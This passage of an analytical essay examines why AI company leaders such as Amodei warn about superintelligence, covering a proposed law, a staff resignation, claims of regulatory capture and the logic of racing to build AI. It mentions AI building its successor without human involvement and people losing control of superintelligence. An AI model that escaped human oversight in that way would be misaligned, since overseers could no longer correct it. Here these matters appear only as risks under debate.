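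Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. To give people time to study a much more capable model, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build its successors, except for safety work. Amodei was harshest about AI that builds its successor without any human involvement, which he called "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do." He had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction three and a half years earlier. The law he was now asking for would let the government stop his own company's training runs.

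### What the staff say

Four days before Amodei's September essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears "the same people express fear privately", according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

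Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

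Coxon's claim about private fear is still hearsay. He named nobody, he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and his job was training models rather than studying their safety. When his colleagues said "broadly accurate", they may not have meant this claim. On the other hand, neither Hubinger nor Amodei played the story down, though both had good reason to while their company prepared to sell shares to the public. Coxon also gave up money to leave. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owns part of OpenAI.

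Staff and executives at Anthropic seem to agree more about the danger than about what to do. Coxon thought the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, which Amodei opposes. Amodei believes AI can be built safely. Hubinger says Anthropic is not clearly on track to work out how, which could be true even if Amodei is right.

Leaders at Meta disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed the July letter and commented that companies are very close to AI that can exceed the best people "on almost every metric of intelligence", and that this will lead to unprecedented social and safety risks. In August, Zuckerberg published a manifesto that played down such concerns. In November, Meta's chief AI officer warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. Treating Zuckerberg's manifesto as Meta's opinion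 would therefore misrepresent the views of some of its most senior scientists.

These employees are not a random sample of the industry. The 1,171 people who signed the letter had a reason to make their views known, and there was no equivalent letter for colleagues who saw no danger. But the staff statements do show that some people who train the models also fear superintelligence, and that the fear is not just something chief executives express to reporters.

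### Warnings as advertising

Warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as both a warning and a "positioning statement." If warnings are a form of advertising, we would expect them to help companies raise money, companies to issue them when they need investors, and executives to be calmer in private than in public.

Anthropic had already filed draft papers for a stock market listing when Amodei published his September essay, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. The company did not delay the listing, and its shares began trading in November. They rose 5% on the day of his second essay, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. But the shares had just had a volatile first week, so one day's rise is weak evidence that investors liked the warning.

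The evidence supports the other two predictions less well. Business Today reports that many investors sold shares after the September calls for a slowdown, and prices fell. Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet publicly traded, so the immediate losses fell on owners of other companies, but a fall in technology shares is bad for a company preparing to list. If Coxon is right, executives are more frightened in private than they admit. A marketing department also wouldn't have chosen to announce that the company has no plan for aligning the AI it is trying to build.

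As a precaution, Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and plans to move more than 100 others. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a large sacrifice to make for publicity, but a very small one if Hubinger is right about the danger. Anthropic released new frontier models earlier in November, and Amodei describes his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

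The advertising explanation also fits poorly with the 2000s and 2010s, when Shane Legg and Sam Altman were already writing about superintelligence as a threat. They can't have been promoting products that didn't exist, though Altman was soon looking for money to start a company. A person may also believe something sincerely and later find that it impresses investors, in which case commercial interest would explain why the warnings are so prominent but not why anyone believes them.

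### Rules that favour incumbents

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was shaping the rules for its own benefit, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In September he had said that if companies have dangerous unreleased models, they should slow down on their own instead of asking the government to intervene. Freedom Bunker reports a similar complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, who argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut everyone else out.

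On paper, the rules Anthropic proposed in June would spare small companies, whereas Le Pogam's argument implies that small companies should be hit hardest. The rules would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and that also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Le Pogam's start-up would presumably be exempt. In November, Amodei also wrote that states should be free to impose stricter safety rules in most areas, and that a company should remain liable for harm even if it has complied with the law, neither of which would obviously favour incumbents.

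A subtler version of the charge is more plausible. A limit on the speed of AI development would protect whoever is ahead when it begins, and a growing rival would face new costs just as it caught up. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* reports that he also wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, including those that anyone can download. That requirement would affect Meta, which is returning to downloadable models.

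A lawsuit that began in California on 18 September accuses leading AI companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and argues that subscribers would get less for their money. Financial Express also reports that venture capitalists suspect the market leaders of using a slowdown to preserve their position, and that Beijing suspects the United States of the same thing.

The companies' positions fit this suspicion but are weak evidence for it. In *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, Griffin and Wagner call OpenAI and Anthropic the clear leaders in the race, and the heads of both want to slow it. Zuckerberg, whose earlier models disappointed Silicon Valley, does not. But a company that is behind could just as easily want a pause, to gain time to catch up. People would have given that explanation if Zuckerberg had supported Amodei, so the suspicion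 would have fitted either choice.

As for Sacks's challenge, Anthropic did delay its next model without waiting for a law. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This roughly fits Amodei's argument that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores it could endanger the public.

### The interest in reassurance

Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, examined how people might use scepticism about superintelligence for political ends, by casting doubt on whether anyone will build it or on whether it would be catastrophic. He thought much of the scepticism at the time was honest, but saw the potential for abuse.

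If commercial interest explains reassurance, the executives whose companies would lose most from a slowdown should be the calmest. Huang and Zuckerberg both fit this pattern. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells much of the hardware that AI companies use. Zuckerberg writes that a policy that delays American models by even a month could significantly endanger American leadership. Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter, and that money pays for the computing power he describes. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports 23 uses of "balance of power" in the manifesto. Meta had also begun a paid campaign in July to promote optimism about AI, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026).

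Financial incentives alone don't explain who agrees with Huang that fears of catastrophe are overblown. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with him, though they have no chips or frontier models to sell. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slowdown, though it would also cost their companies money.

Politicians have their own reasons to reassure people. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax" and says that whoever wins AI wins. He argues that slowing down would help China. That argument would be much harder to make if he believed that AI posed a serious risk of extinction, so his policy gives him a reason to deny the danger. Yet he signed an accord that asks companies to check their models' alignment and make sure the models don't accidentally hack anyone.

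Of Baum's two kinds of doubt, only doubt about catastrophic misalignment is good for a company that sells AI. Meta gains nothing by denying that superintelligence is coming, since it hopes to supply it. The ideal sales pitch is that superintelligence will arrive soon and be safe, which is close to what Zuckerberg says. Commercial interest should therefore lead executives to believe in superintelligence but not in catastrophic misalignment. Warnings can help a company only indirectly, by making its product seem powerful or by bringing in helpful rules, and the evidence for both effects is mixed. Commercial interest is therefore a poor explanation for why Amodei, Altman and Musk hold both beliefs.

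### Why they build what they fear

Even if Amodei and his colleagues are sincere, it's strange to build something you think might kill everyone. Part of Amodei's answer is that AI could do enormous good, such as curing most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also argues that if careful people refused to build AI, authoritarian governments would end up with it instead.

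Coxon heard a blunter version of this inside Anthropic, where he says people "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He left because he no longer accepted that reasoning. He also told Mills that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described the same problem in a comment on the July letter. He wrote that going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

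Amodei adds that a careful company can improve the others, which he calls a "race to the top". In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei says that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies usually become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit outside evaluators is an example of one company copying another. But Mowshowitz says evaluators are not getting as much access as employees, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

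A careful company makes the world safer if the methods its rivals copy from it lower the risk of catastrophe by more than the extra competition raises it. Suppose that without the company, someone builds superintelligence anyway and the risk is 30%. If the company joins in and rivals copy its methods, the risk falls by six percentage points. But rivals also have another competitor to beat, so everyone hurries. If the hurry adds two points, the risk is 26% and the founders were right to build, but if it adds ten, the risk is 34% and they should have stayed out.

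It can therefore be rational to build something that you think has a one-in-four chance of causing a catastrophe. But nobody can measure either effect, and somebody who badly wants to build AI will be tempted to overestimate the first and underestimate the second. OpenAI and Anthropic each began as an alternative to an existing company and became another competitor.

The argument also supports taking part in the race more than winning it. Mowshowitz notes that a company can lead a race to the top from second place, by Amodei's account. Being first matters more if the worry is what an authoritarian government would do with superintelligence. But Amodei thinks American companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long they could slow down alone.

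If the race were the only reason to build AI, a worldwide ban that everyone obeyed would remove that reason. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed an American law that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A treaty might make a pause feasible, but wouldn't by itself make one desirable to someone who expects AI to cure most diseases. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. If he wouldn't, he is building AI mainly because he thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk, and he would presumably continue even without competitors. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe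 that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz objects that he hasn't explained how the company would find that out in time.
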